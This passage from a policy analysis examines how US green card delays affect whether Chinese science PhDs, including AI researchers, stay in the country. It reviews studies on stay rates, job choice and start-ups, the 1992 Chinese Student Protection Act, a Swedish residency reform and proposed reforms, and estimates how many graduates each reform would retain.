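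Graduates may have been too optimistic about getting an H-1B, or may have learned only at work how much temporary status would restrict them. In that case the queue affected them after graduation, and it is odd that the delay three years later did not predict whether they left. Perhaps a queue weakens people's plans to stay if they know about it from the start, but not if it appears after they have bought a house, though there is too little data to tell.

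Diethorn raised a different problem with timing. The gap in the Visa Bulletin often differed greatly from how long people actually waited. In May 2007 the Indian cutoff suggested a delay of more than four years, but two months later the State Department removed the cutoff, so an applicant whose employer had just paid for fast processing waited about two months. By his calculation, Chinese and Indians who applied before June 2010 waited about equally long, although the bulletin showed a longer gap for Indians. For later applicants, the wait rose to about ten years for Indians and four for the Chinese.

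A graduate in 2007 could not have known any of this in advance, so the published gap may still be the better guide to what people expected. MacGarvie and Kahn's journal version uses a different average. Diethorn describes it as covering three years and giving most weight to the queue one year after the doctorate, which is closer to when many graduates file. The Chinese estimate changed only from 2.4 to 2.1. But when Diethorn used the same measures to study who joined start-ups, longer delays did not have consistently larger effects, and he based his main results on whether a queue existed at all.

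### Leaving sooner or leaving for good

Some Chinese graduates plan to go home after a few years of working in the United States, and a long queue might make them leave sooner without changing where they end up. Khosla (2017) describes this possibility with a simple model in *Wait Time for Permanent Residency and the Retention of Immigrant Doctoral Recipients*. In the model, someone who plans to work in the United States for eight years goes home after three because she gets less out of those years on a restricted visa. The queue then lowers the stay rate three years after graduation but not ten years after.

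Her estimates fit that pattern. Each year of waiting cut the share still in the United States by 5.5 percentage points among people up to two years past the doctorate, and by 1.2 points among those three to five years past it. From the sixth year on, she found no effect distinguishable from zero. *Wait time for permanent residency and the retention of immigrant doctoral recipients* (Khosla, 2018), a journal article, reached the same conclusion.

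If she is right, a faster queue would keep people for a few extra years but lead few more to stay permanently. Kahn and MacGarvie replied that she had too little data to tell, because she used only the 2010 and 2013 surveys. Anyone who faced a queue at graduation and was six years past the doctorate by the 2013 survey must have finished between late 2005 and early 2007. Hardly anyone in her group nine to eleven years past the doctorate had faced a queue even a year after graduating, so finding no effect in that group is very weak evidence that there is none.

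Kahn and MacGarvie also objected that Khosla's choice to group people into four bands by years since the doctorate was arbitrary. She used the bands to separate the effects of graduation year, years since graduation and survey year. The first two always add up to the third, so nobody can separate all three effects without an extra assumption.

They tested for lasting effects by dropping postdocs and anyone within three years of graduating. The Chinese effect was still 2.1 points a year. That is evidence against a purely short-lived effect, but it combines people four years out with people more than ten years out, so it doesn't directly test Khosla's claim about the sixth year onwards. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Khosla's estimate for years six to eight was a drop of 0.9 points, with a plausible range from a drop of 2.1 points to a small rise.

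When the survey recontacted graduates it had found outside the United States, 96.7 percent were still abroad. This doesn't settle the dispute either, because someone who left in year three but would otherwise have gone home in year eight would also stay abroad.

Khosla's estimate for new graduates, 5.5 points per year of waiting, is certainly too high for the Chinese. She put China's EB-2 cutoff in January 2016 at March 2012, a gap of nearly four years, which at that rate should have reduced the stay rate of new Chinese graduates by about 21 points. But Corrigan and colleagues found 94 percent of the 2014–15 Chinese graduates in the United States in early 2017, so the stay rate without the queue would have been 115 percent. The 2.4-point estimate implies 103 percent. Survey error could account for the extra 3 points, but they are another reason to prefer a figure below 2.4.

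*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of interruptions to research grants, includes a method for estimating the share of departures caused by the queue. It multiplies the number of Chinese and Indian graduates by 7.6 percentage points, the journal version's estimate of the effect of having any queue, and divides by all departures. With the sample sizes and stay rates in the working paper, this gives about 7 percent. That is too high, because it also applies the effect to people who graduated before October 2005. The 7 percent is a share of departures by all nationalities, and most people who left were neither Chinese nor Indian.

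The queue's estimated share of departures is far larger for the Chinese alone. About 12.5 percent of the Chinese observations were of people living abroad. If 60 percent of the Chinese had faced a queue when they graduated, and the queue lowered their stay rate by 9.5 points, it caused nearly half of all Chinese departures. That is hard to reconcile with how rarely returnees mention visas, even after accounting for newspapers' interest in senior people who already had green cards.

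### Universities and the cap

Kahn and MacGarvie state in a footnote that employees of universities, hospitals and other nonprofits are exempt from the limit on employment-based green cards. They repeat the claim in a shorter 2018 conference paper, *Immigration Policy and Stay Rates of STEM PhDs*. If it were true, an AI professor from China would not have to queue.

This appears to be a mistake. The provision they cite, section 103 of the American Competitiveness in the Twenty-first Century Act, exempts universities from the annual limit on H-1B visas, not green cards. Chinese professors and engineers face the same annual limits on EB-1 and EB-2 green cards and the same cutoff dates.

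They expected the queue to push Chinese graduates into universities, but found no such shift. They suggested that scientists might have strong preferences for academic or industrial work. A simpler explanation is that university jobs did not exempt graduates from the queue. The mistake about the exemption does not undermine the main estimate, which counts graduates with every kind of employer.

### Science and income at home

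Among the home-country conditions Kahn and MacGarvie studied, the strongest factor in whether graduates stayed was the quality of the country's research in their field, measured by citations per paper. A 10 percent rise in citations was associated with a stay rate about 1.5 percentage points lower, roughly the same drop as from seven or eight months of green card delay. Doubling citations would lower the rate by about 11 points, almost as much as a five-year queue. Graduates from countries outside the top 50 in papers published were at least nine points more likely to stay than those from the top 20.

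Income per person in the home country made no difference to stay rates once the researchers accounted for science. Without the science measures, each rise of ten percentage points in home income relative to American income went with a stay rate about one point lower. They interpret this to mean that richer countries attract scientists back by building better research systems. Research spending as a share of the economy had no clear effect of its own.

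These figures rest heavily on differences between countries. Swiss graduates are more likely to go home than Nigerian ones, and Swiss papers collect more citations, but that doesn't mean a Chinese graduate becomes 11 percentage points more likely to leave when Chinese citations double. The Chinese graduates in the sample were much more likely to stay than the model would predict from their country's science and income, so other factors clearly affected their decisions.

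*Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about income, finding that more migrant software developers went home as incomes there caught up. It tracked developers around the world through their public profiles on an online platform, and compared migrants on the same route at different times so that lasting features such as distance and language could not distort the result. It recorded 8.8 percent returning within five years, but warned that the true rate is higher because people are slow to update their locations.

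Developers work mainly for companies, so wages at home should matter more to them than citations. Both should matter to AI researchers. But neither average income nor citation counts would have reflected the arrival of a company like DeepSeek, which could offer a new PhD good pay and frontier research in Hangzhou.

Kahn and MacGarvie checked whether the queue had a larger effect in fields where China or India was stronger, and found no difference. In their conclusion, they predicted that the queue would do more damage as Chinese science improved, because more graduates would have a good alternative. That is plausible, but their data do not support it.

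### A cleaner experiment in Sweden

Nobody seems to have repeated the American analysis with surveys taken after 2015. The best recent evidence comes from Sweden, where the rules changed more abruptly and for a more clearly defined group. Before July 2014, doctoral students from outside Europe had to work in Sweden for four years after graduating to qualify for permanent residence. A reform let them apply as soon as they finished and let their spouses work during the doctorate.

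Khan and Lundberg (2026), in *Permanent residency policy and skilled immigration*, used records on every doctoral student who graduated in Sweden between 2008 and 2017. They compared students from outside Europe with Swedes and other Europeans, who could already stay without the reform. The two groups' stay rates moved in parallel before the reform. Afterwards, students from outside Europe became 10.5 percentage points more likely to be living in Sweden three years after graduating, up from about 58 percent. The rise was 13.2 points for the 2015–17 graduates, who had spent longer under the new rules. The rise was larger in science and engineering than in other fields.

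Dividing 10.5 points by the four years the reform removed gives 2.6 points a year, close to the American estimates. Part of the match may be coincidence. The Swedish reform also helped spouses, and it replaced an uncertain route with a dependable one, which may matter more than the years saved. Sweden also had more room for improvement, since about four in ten of these students were leaving, compared with one or two in ten Chinese PhDs in the United States.

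The Swedish students had enrolled before the reform, so they cannot have chosen Sweden because of it. This removes a serious source of error, but it also means the 10.5 points measure only retention. Khan and Lundberg also looked at whether easier residence attracted new doctoral students, and found that the number registering fell. They put little weight on the fall because Sweden had introduced tuition fees for foreign master's students in 2011, and its master's programmes supply some of its doctoral students. Still, they found no sign that faster permanent residence attracted more doctoral students.

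The reform also changed what students did while still in Sweden. Enrolment in state Swedish classes rose by 6.2 points compared with other Europeans, though permanent residence required no language test. Single students became 3.4 points more likely to marry or find a partner during the doctorate. Learning the language and having a partner both make it harder to leave later, so an early promise of residence may keep people partly by giving them reasons to settle.

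### AI researchers after 2015

The American study covers graduates only through June 2013, more than a decade before DeepSeek released R1. Kahn and MacGarvie did not report a separate estimate for computer science, which made up only 7 percent of the Chinese doctorates. Electrical and computer engineering made up another 14 percent.

The study grouped fields by how much employers depended on foreign graduates. In the group that includes computer science, mathematics and engineering, a year of delay lowered the Chinese stay rate by 2.25 percentage points, against 2.76 in other fields, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So high salaries in these fields did not protect employers from the effect of the delay, at least at 2010 pay levels. The effect also did not clearly depend on the university's rank, although Chinese graduates of the top universities, whom AI laboratories most want,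 were somewhat more likely to leave for other reasons.

Several changes since then have made a long wait easier to live with. Besides the work permits for H-1B spouses and the 2022 guidance on national interest waivers, a 2017 rule lets workers whose petition has been approved for at least 180 days keep the petition if their employer goes out of business, according to Diethorn. With these changes, each year of delay should cause fewer people to leave.

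The EB-1 queue has the opposite effect. Chinese applicants rarely faced one in the years the study covered, so an outstanding researcher could try to avoid the EB-2 wait by applying for EB-1. EB-1 now has a backlog of more than three years. The overall green card queue has also grown. Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* (2026) estimates that about 1.2 million people are waiting.

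The effect of worse relations with China is harder to guess. Fear of losing a visa would make the queue matter more, but fear of an investigation can drive out people who already have green cards. China's own AI industry has also given many more people a job worth leaving for. The Survey of Doctorate Recipients has continued since 2015 and now includes Chinese graduates who have lived through these changes. Running the same regression on the newer rounds would show whether the estimate still holds.

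## What a green card changes for those who get one

The wait also disadvantages researchers who stay in the United States, because temporary status limits which jobs they can take and makes it riskier to leave one. The best evidence on what a green card changes for them comes from the early 1990s, when Congress gave permanent residence to tens of thousands of Chinese citizens at once and let them skip the queue.

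### The Chinese Student Protection Act

On 4 June 1989, the Chinese army crushed student-led protests for political reform around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The US government then suspended forced departures of Chinese citizens already in the country, and in April 1990 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that extended this protection until 1 January 1994. The order also let them work and waived a rule that requires many exchange visitors to return home for two years.

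This protection was temporary, and Congress replaced it with the Chinese Student Protection Act, which Bush signed on 9 October 1992. The Independent Federation of Chinese Students and Scholars wrote a release about the signing that morning, *Protection Act Signed Into Law* (1992).

Applicants under the *Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992* did not have to be students. They had to have been in the United States at some point between 5 June 1989 and 11 April 1990, and to have lived there continuously since, apart from brief trips. They also could not have spent more than 90 days in China between April 1990 and October 1992. The law treated them as if they had approved petitions in EB-3, the category for skilled workers, and exempted them from labour certification and the per-country cap. They had twelve months from 1 July 1993 to apply. The president could have cancelled the offer by certifying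 that it was safe to return to China, but did not.

Sources disagree about how many people benefited. Immigration History's *Chinese Student Protection Act (1992)* gives about 50,000, while the economist Xiaohuan Lan's *The Effects of Green Cards on the Wages and Innovations of New PhDs* gives more than 80,000. The best count is in the State Department's *Offset in the Per-Country Numerical Level for China−Mainland Born Immigrant Visas*, which records 54,396 green cards, 41,684 of them in the three months after applications opened. Lan's figure probably includes everyone the protective measures covered, including some who never applied and others who got a green card another way.

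Only a minority of these people were scientists. Lan cites research finding that most were not students and had been living in the country illegally. But the act cut the share of Chinese PhDs who held temporary visas at graduation from more than 90 percent to about a quarter in 1994 and 1995.

### Charging the visas to China's quota

Congress meant to deduct these green cards from China's later allowance. The law cut China's annual limit by 1,000 until the deductions matched the number issued, and visas that China's applicants left unused also counted towards the total. By September 2006 the State Department had offset 38,539 green cards, 24,539 of them with unused visas.

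The repayment did little harm to the researchers who came later. When China was at its cap, the law took 300 of the 1,000 visas from EB-3 and 700 from EB-5, the investor category. In the State Department's *Annual Numerical Limits* for fiscal 2013, China's EB-1 and EB-2 allotments were the same as every other country's. *Department of State Published Annual Numerical Immigrant Visa Limits for FY2020*, from the investor-visa trade association IIUSA, reported that about 700 visas remained to be deducted that year and that this would very likely be the last deduction. AILA's *Annual Numerical Limits* (2020), which covers the following year, shows no separate figure for China.

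### Better-paid jobs outside the university

The act works as a natural experiment, an event that happens to give something to some people and not to others like them. Eligibility depended on being in the United States during a ten-month period. GovInfo's *Chinese Student Protection Act*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists Senate debates on the bill from May 1992, two years after the last qualifying date, so nobody could have travelled to the United States in order to qualify.

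Lan's *Permanent Visas and Temporary Jobs* compares eligible and ineligible Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates between 1994 and 2000, inferring eligibility from the date they started graduate school. At graduation, 91 percent of the eligible group held green cards, compared with 21 percent of the others. The two groups were similar in sex and marital status, and about a quarter of each had attended one of the top 20 programmes in their field.

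Eligible graduates were about eight percentage points less likely to take a postdoctoral post. Some eligible graduates had no green card and some ineligible graduates had one, so the card's effect must be larger than that gap. Lan estimated it at 14 points, about a quarter of the average postdoc rate of 57 percent. In biology, where a postdoc is standard training, the effect was nine points.

Universities could hire foreign postdocs easily, while many companies and government laboratories would not sponsor a visa. This affected pay because postdocs earned little more than half as much as other new PhDs.

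In the later study, Lan looked at what people were doing in 2001. Two-thirds of the Chinese who graduated in 1993–96 had a green card by graduation, compared with 29 percent of those who graduated in 1997–2000. The earlier graduates would have earned more anyway because they had worked longer. To allow for that, Lan subtracted the earnings gap between Americans who graduated in the same two periods and then repeated the calculation with immigrants from other countries.

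| Effect on the 1993–96 Chinese graduates | Compared with Americans | Compared with other immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | +9% | +8% |
| Total earnings | +10% | +12% |
| Share working in academia | −7 points | no clear difference |
| Journal articles since 1995 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Share with a US patent since 1995 | +8 points | +7 points |

The 9 percent gain, four to eight years after the PhD, probably understates how much a green card helped someone who would not otherwise have gotten one, because the average includes people whose status the act did not change. But Chinese graduates may start further behind Americans and catch up with experience, which would make the older group look better even without the act. The similar result for other immigrants makes that less likely to be the main explanation.

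Most of the gain seems to come from moving to a different type of job. Among new PhDs in the 1990s, Lan found no significant pay gap between temporary visa holders and Americans, either among postdocs or among those in other jobs. Green cards let people leave postdoctoral posts, which paid less. Their departure also left fewer postdocs, which by Lan's estimate raised the pay of American postdocs relative to other American PhDs by about 14 percent between 1992 and 1995.

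Orrenius, Zavodny and Kerr (2012) found gains among a wider group. They used the 1990 and 2000 censuses to compare immigrants from mainland China with those from Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, whom the act did not cover. Highly educated mainlanders made significant gains in employment and earnings relative to the others over the decade. Mainlanders who arrived in time to benefit from the act also had higher relative earnings in 2000 than those who arrived too late. Some of this gain must have come from permission to work, which new PhDs already have during OPT, so Lan's estimate is the better guide for researchers.

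Even Lan's figures may not apply to AI. Chinese PhDs in the 1990s were concentrated in biology and chemistry, where a postdoc is often the default next step. A new PhD in machine learning can usually choose among several companies willing to sponsor a visa, so a green card would probably raise her pay less.

### Why the act is weak evidence on staying

Almost all Chinese PhDs stayed in the United States in the 1990s, with or without a green card. Of those who graduated between 1994 and 2000, 98 percent of the eligible group and 97 percent of the others stayed after their degrees, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tax records show that even among Chinese who graduated on temporary visas in 1996, 96 percent were still in the country in 2001. With so few people leaving, a green card could hardly have raised the rate.

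The crackdown had also made returning unattractive, whatever visa a person held, and China's economy offered scientists much less than it does today. The law excluded anyone who had moved back to China for more than 90 days, so it selected people who had stayed. Because beneficiaries already had to be in the United States, the act provides no evidence on whether the offer of a green card attracts new students. The effect of green card delays on leaving appears only in data on people who graduated after 2000, when going home had become a better option.

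### Changing jobs

Workers waiting for a green card change employers less than they would like. Diethorn cites two studies, by Hunt and Xie (2019) and by Wang (2021), in which the rate of job changes jumped when workers received permanent residence. Wang found a larger jump among Chinese and Indian workers, who wait longest. Part of the jump comes from moves that workers had postponed, so the rate in the months after a green card overstates the permanent effect. The delay still matters, because a researcher who postpones a move for five years spends those years in a job she wants to leave.

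Economists call this job lock. It could let employers underpay people who cannot easily leave, but there is little evidence that it does. Wang found that firms gained only a little from it. Michael Roach and John Skrentny surveyed nearly 1,600 American and foreign PhDs about their first industry research jobs, and found no significant difference in pay or hours, according to a Cornell University release, *Rethink immigration policy for STEM doctorates* (2021).

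In the same survey, 67 percent of Chinese PhDs had a first employer that sponsored them for an H-1B. Roach and Skrentny concluded that employers used the visa to cover the years between OPT and the green card, not as a long trial period, and typically began sponsoring the worker for permanent residence within two or three years. They argued that this sequence favours companies like Google and Amazon over start-ups, which may find sponsorship too expensive or troublesome.

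### Avoiding young companies

Diethorn tested whether the green card queue itself keeps researchers away from start-ups. Start-ups are more likely to close than large companies, and in the years he studied, a worker whose sponsor closed too early in the process had to start over with a new employer. A longer queue leaves more time for that to happen.

Suppose one in ten start-ups closes each year, compared with one in fifty large companies. Over a five-year wait for a green card, a researcher would have a 41 percent chance of losing her sponsor at a start-up and a 10 percent chance at a large company. Someone who would accept the 10 percent risk of a one-year wait at a start-up might well refuse the 41 percent risk of a five-year wait there.

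His data come from the federal survey of PhDs and cover people who graduated between 2001 and 2010 and worked in American industry within ten years of graduating. Before the queue appeared, 19 percent of the Chinese graduates in this group worked at a company less than five years old at some point in that decade. Diethorn estimates that the queue cut this by 9.2 percentage points, or nearly half. Indian graduates showed no clear response.

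He compared the Chinese graduates with Americans, permanent residents and temporary residents from other countries. The effect was smaller when he used only temporary residents as the comparison group, and when he allowed for different trends in each field, but it remained statistically significant both times. He also found no drop among Chinese graduates of 2004, when the H-1B cap fell, so the lower cap is unlikely to be the cause. The results were similar when he counted only each person's first observed industry job, which suggests that the queue affected people's first choice of employer more than their later moves.

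The main reason for caution is that MacGarvie and Kahn had also looked for an effect on work at small start-ups and found nothing significant. The federal survey did not ask about start-ups in 2006 and 2008, so it missed people who joined a young company and left between rounds.

The effect is probably weaker now that the 2017 rule and the national interest waiver make it easier to keep a place in the queue when an employer closes. But an employee of a failed start-up still has only 60 days to find a new sponsor.

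### Founding an AI company

Neufeld (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, reports that immigrants founded 60 percent of the top AI start-ups in the United States. That figure covers every nationality and includes founders who may have had green cards for decades. It therefore shows how much immigrants matter to the industry, but not how many more companies they would found if the green card queue were shorter.

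None of the studies above measures that directly. Diethorn counted people who worked at young companies, and Lan counted patents. But there are signs of unmet demand. In earlier research that Diethorn cites, Roach and Skrentny found that foreign PhD students were more likely than Americans to say they wanted to found or join a start-up. They were as likely as Americans to get start-up offers but half as likely to accept one. After getting a green card, those who had begun at established firms were more likely to move to a start-up than to another established firm.

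If Lin starts an AI company in 2028 and it fails, she will keep her place in the green card queue but may lose her right to live in the country. If she were on an H-1B, the company would have to pay her the going wage, though many founders pay themselves almost nothing in the first year. It might also owe the proposed $103,265 fee. An O-1 would avoid the fee, but her right to stay would still depend on the company surviving. With a green card, she could live on savings, close the company if it failed and take as long as she needed to find another job.

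Lan cautioned that the estimates apply to a green card received at graduation, and that people who have worked for several years may find it harder to change employers because they have built up skills specific to one. If Lin gets her green card in 2036, she will be free to start the company ten years after her doctorate, when her idea from graduate school will probably be out of date.

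## Which reforms would matter, and how many people they would move

Only Congress can lift the limits that create the green card queue. Of the main proposals, exempting science PhDs from the limits would shorten Chinese researchers' wait the most. Removing the per-country cap would help them in EB-1 but do little in EB-2, at least at first. The remaining options affect who can join the queue, and would either lengthen it or leave it the same length.

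If Congress cut the green card wait for Chinese applicants to that of most other countries, roughly 450 to 520 more Chinese PhDs from each graduating class might stay in the United States, about 50 of them computer scientists. That gain would disappear if one-tenth fewer Chinese students started American doctorates.

| Option | Whom it reaches | Effect on the Chinese queue | Status in December 2026 |
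|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt STEM graduates from the limits | PhDs, some master's graduates and their families | Takes them out of it | Passed the House in 2022, never became law |
| Remove the per-country cap | Everyone in the queue | Shortens EB-1, barely changes EB-2 at first | Each chamber passed a version by 2020, never became law |
| Approve more leading researchers in EB-1 | People with a strong record | None, or lengthens it | Category exists, approvals at a record low |
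| Approve more national interest waivers | PhDs without an employer's petition | Lengthens it | In force, about half approved |
| Gold card | People who pay $1 million, or whose employer pays $2 million | Uses the same visas | In force, under challenge in court |

### Exempting STEM graduates

The House of Representatives passed an exemption in February 2022 as part of the America COMPETES Act, a large bill on economic competition with China. The exemption covered people with a STEM doctorate from an American research university or an equivalent one abroad, some holders of American master's degrees, and their spouses and children, according to the Association of American Universities' comparison of the House and Senate bills. Lin would still have had to qualify for a green card, but not queue for it.

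Two lawyers, Hutson and Liu, estimated in *Will Immigration Provisions in the COMPETES Act Survive Conference Negotiations?* (2022) that 3,000 to 5,000 PhDs a year would benefit. The number would probably be higher now, since Chinese and Indian citizens together earn about 8,700 American science and engineering doctorates a year and most of these graduates stay.

Taking 4,000 researchers and their families out of the queue would also free more than 8,000 visas a year for the people still in it. The total is more than twice the number of researchers because spouses and children use more than half of employment-based green cards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Employment-Based Immigration Backlog* (2020).

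The Senate's competition bill had no such provision. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, insisted that Congress deal with immigration in a separate bill. Several other Republicans were more receptive, including Todd Young, who had sponsored the Senate bill. John Cornyn was open to the House provisions but warned against adding anything that would keep the rest from passing.

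Talks between the chambers then stalled, and Senate leaders turned to a slimmer semiconductor manufacturing bill that left immigration out (Gilmer and Kreighbaum, *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim*). An attempt to attach a similar measure to the House's annual defence bill had failed the week before. That autumn, Senator Richard Durbin proposed the measure again as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill (Wilt 2022, *Plan to Grant More Green Cards to STEM Graduates Resurfaces*). Congress didn't adopt his version, which covered people with American degrees at master's level or above and required a job offer.

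The idea still has supporters. In *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called for a dedicated green card category for graduates in computer science, engineering and biology.

### Removing the per-country cap

In July 2019 the House voted 365 to 65 to remove the per-country cap from employment-based green cards. The Senate passed its own version in December 2020, but the two chambers never agreed on a final text. To get the bill through the Senate, its sponsors had to accept a rule requiring applicants affiliated with China's military or Communist Party to apply from China, according to the Center for Immigration Studies, which opposed the bill.

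Advocates such as FWD.us (*Per-Country Cap Reform*) object that the per-country cap makes people wait longer because of where they were born. Without the cap, the government would issue green cards in order of priority date alone. But the bill added no visas, so every year taken off one person's wait would be added to someone else's.

In March 2020, the Congressional Research Service projected the effect on each nationality, measured in the years a newly approved applicant would wait for a green card.

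| Applicants born in | EB-1, cap kept | EB-1, cap removed | EB-2, cap kept | EB-2, cap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, joining in fiscal 2020 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| China, joining in fiscal 2030 | 15 | 7 | 51 | 37 |
| India, joining in fiscal 2030 | 18 | 7 | 436 | 37 |
| Most other countries, joining in fiscal 2030 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 37 |

Indians would gain most from a single line for all countries. Chinese applicants would gain in EB-1, where they were about a fifth of the queue but received about an eighth of the visas. They would gain hardly at all in EB-2 for the first decade, because they made up about 9 percent of that queue and were already receiving about 8 percent of its visas.

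NoticeWatch lists India's EB-2 cutoff for November 2026 as 1 November 2013, almost eight years behind China's. If Congress merged the countries' lines today with no transition, hardly any EB-2 visas would go to Chinese applicants until the government had worked through almost eight years of Indian cases. In EB-1, India's cutoff is only six months behind China's, so a merged line would reach Chinese applicants quickly.

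The long-range projections of wait times deserve little trust. The Congressional Research Service expected a Chinese applicant who joined the EB-2 queue in October 2019 to wait 18 years, but the cutoff had passed that date well before December 2026. The projection assumed a fixed supply of visas, but the pandemic left so many family-sponsored visas unused that the employment total roughly doubled for two years. The projected direction of changes in wait times is more reliable, since it depends on the size of each country's queue.

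The change would make people from other countries wait longer. Lin's German labmate, who now faces no queue in EB-1, would have to wait in the same queue as Lin. Graduates from countries other than China and India earn almost half of the science doctorates awarded to temporary visa holders, and they are already more likely to leave than Chinese and Indian graduates. If they reacted to a long wait as Chinese graduates did after 2005, the United States could lose about as many researchers as the change helped it keep.

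To protect American workers, the Center for Immigration Studies proposed keeping the cap until Congress replaced the whole system with one that chose the most highly qualified applicants each year and made the rest reapply. If the new system ignored birthplace, a strong AI researcher from China might do better under it than under a merged queue, but would not keep a place in line if rejected.

### Easier petitions

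Congress has not created a green card category for AI researchers. The nearest existing route for a well-known researcher is the extraordinary-ability petition in EB-1, which has become much harder to get approved. USCIS approved 74.7 percent of these petitions in the last quarter of 2024 but 32.2 percent between April and June 2026, the lowest quarterly rate on record (Espinoza Jaen 2026, *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026*). Over the same period, the approval rate for the O-1, a temporary visa with a similar standard, never fell below 91 percent.

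Lawyers complained that officers increasingly used their own judgement of who is exceptional, even when a candidate met the listed criteria. *Denials Explode for Melania's 'Einstein Visa' Under Trump* (Neal, 2026), which summarised a Washington Post investigation, quoted a Memphis lawyer whose client was denied despite having raised more than $60 million for his companies. "They're killing AI entrepreneurs," the lawyer said. The Post could not establish that the administration had ordered the change, and noted that weaker petitions and a depleted workforce could also explain it.

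USCIS could reverse this without Congress. That would immediately help people from countries with no EB-1 queue, but a Chinese researcher would still wait behind the August 2023 cutoff, and higher approval rates would add people to the line. A fast route for named researchers would work for Chinese candidates only if Congress exempted it from the visa limits. Admitting 500 researchers a year with their families would take a little over 1,000 visas, less than 1 percent of the annual minimum.

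The national interest waiver has the same limitation. After USCIS issued friendlier guidance for STEM graduates in 2022, petitions tripled, from about 22,000 that year to 66,000 in fiscal 2025. Myles Ma (2026), writing for a law firm in *EB‑2 NIW Approval Rate in 2026*, reported that the approval rate fell from 95.7 to 55.2 percent over the same years. The rate reached a low of 35.7 percent in the summer of 2025 and had recovered to 55.3 percent by the spring of 2026. By then more than 96,000 petitions were pending, and a decision took about 30 months unless the applicant paid for faster processing.

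USCIS approved 717 waivers for people born in China between April and June 2026. At that pace it would approve about 2,900 a year, and these people and their family members would need at least 5,700 green cards. China is guaranteed about 2,800 EB-2 green cards in a year with the minimum number of visas. Waivers alone are therefore lengthening the Chinese EB-2 queue, although some of these people will get their green cards through EB-1. A more generous waiver would help Lin join the queue, but it would also add more people to it.

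The administration has meanwhile made the last step, applying for permanent residence, less certain. In late May 2026 a USCIS memo directed foreigners to apply from their home countries except in extraordinary circumstances. *Business lobbying, court ruling rattle Trump's green card crackdown* (Samson, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and technology companies lobbied privately against the policy, and that by June a court ruling had put it in doubt. That autumn unions, families and immigrant groups asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to block it (Law360, *Trump's Green Card Policy Shift Must Be Blocked, Groups Say*). A Chinese researcher who had to leave California and wait for an interview in Guangzhou would risk a long security check after her wait in the queue. Reforms that shorten the queue would be worth less to her while that policy remained possible.

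### The gold card

President Trump created the gold card by executive order in September 2025. Someone who gives the government $1 million, or whose employer gives $2 million, can apply for a green card in EB-1 or EB-2, and officials treat the gift as evidence that the applicant meets the category's standard. The government began taking applications in December 2025. A court filing reported in May 2026 showed that 338 people had applied, 165 had paid the $15,000 processing fee and 59 had moved on to the Department of Homeland Security's forms, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

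The American Association of University Professors sued to stop the gold card programme in February 2026, and the United Auto Workers, a union with many academic members, joined the case in May. The government asked the court to dismiss the case. Public Citizen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in August, argues that every gold card leaves one fewer visa for people who qualify on merit. It describes the trade-off as direct for applicants from China and India, who use their countries' full shares every year.

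The programme is still too small to matter much. If a third of the 338 applicants were born in China and each brought one relative, they would use about 4 percent of a year's Chinese allotment in the two categories. It is also of little use to an AI company that wants to keep a Chinese researcher, because the card is an ordinary EB-1 or EB-2 visa and the per-country cap still applies. Paying $2 million would make approval easier but would not shorten the queue.

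### How many more would stay

In November 2026, China's EB-2 cutoff was three and a half years behind that of most other countries. Kahn and MacGarvie estimate that each year of delay lowers the stay rate by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points. At that rate, closing the gap would raise the Chinese stay rate by 7.4 to 8.4 points. Their separate estimates for each length of wait imply a similar gain of 6.7 points from cutting the wait from five years to two.

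Universities awarded 16,738 science and engineering doctorates to temporary visa holders in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). ITIF, using 2023 data, puts the Chinese share of these doctorates at 37 percent and the Indian share at 15 percent. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025), which covers all fields, is consistent with those shares. So about 6,200 Chinese citizens earn these doctorates each year, and closing the gap would keep about 460 to 520 of them.

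The number in AI is much smaller. Temporary visa holders earned 58 percent of computer science doctorates in 2024, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025). If roughly 3,000 people earn computer science doctorates each year, and 37 percent of the foreign graduates are Chinese, about 640 Chinese computer scientists finish annually. Closing the gap would keep about 50 of them. Including electrical and computer engineering, which made up 14 percent of the Chinese doctorates in the delay study, would raise the number kept to between 110 and 130.

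These numbers are based on the assumption that the extra delay a graduate expects equals the gap between cutoffs, but that gap changes a great deal. UT Southwestern's *June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) shows that most countries had no EB-2 queue that month.

| Bulletin | Gap between China and most countries, EB-2 | Rise in Chinese stay rate | Extra PhDs staying per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 5.6 to 6.4 points | 350 to 400 |
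| June 2026 | 4 years 9 months | 10.0 to 11.4 points | 620 to 710 |
| November 2026 | 3 years 6 months | 7.4 to 8.4 points | 460 to 520 |

Graduates are unlikely to revise their plans every time the State Department moves a date, so the true figure is probably within this range. The November figure has the advantage of being near the middle.

The estimate also assumes that the average effect for people who graduated between 2001 and 2013 holds for AI researchers finishing now, who have easier H-1B rules but also better jobs to return to. The more cautious figure of just under two points a year would lower the November estimate to about 410. If Khosla is right that the queue mainly makes people leave sooner than they otherwise would, many of the 410 would stay a few years longer and then go home.

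Removing the per-country cap would not produce this gain, because Chinese applicants in a merged EB-2 line would still wait longer than Germans do now. Only extra visas or an exemption could shorten their wait that much. An exemption would do more than close the gap with Germans, because it would remove the whole five-year wait. At the same rates, it would keep between 670 and 770 people from each class, but another limit applies to an estimate that large.

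### The ceiling on retention

In the newest federal count, 17 percent of Chinese PhDs were living abroad about five years after graduating, or about 1,050 people in a class of 6,200. Closing the gap in waiting times would keep 460 to 520 of them only if that gap caused nearly half of all departures. An exemption would keep 670 to 770 only if it prevented about two-thirds or more. Both estimates look too high, since returnees so rarely mention visas. If the gap caused a quarter of departures, closing it would keep about 260 people a year.

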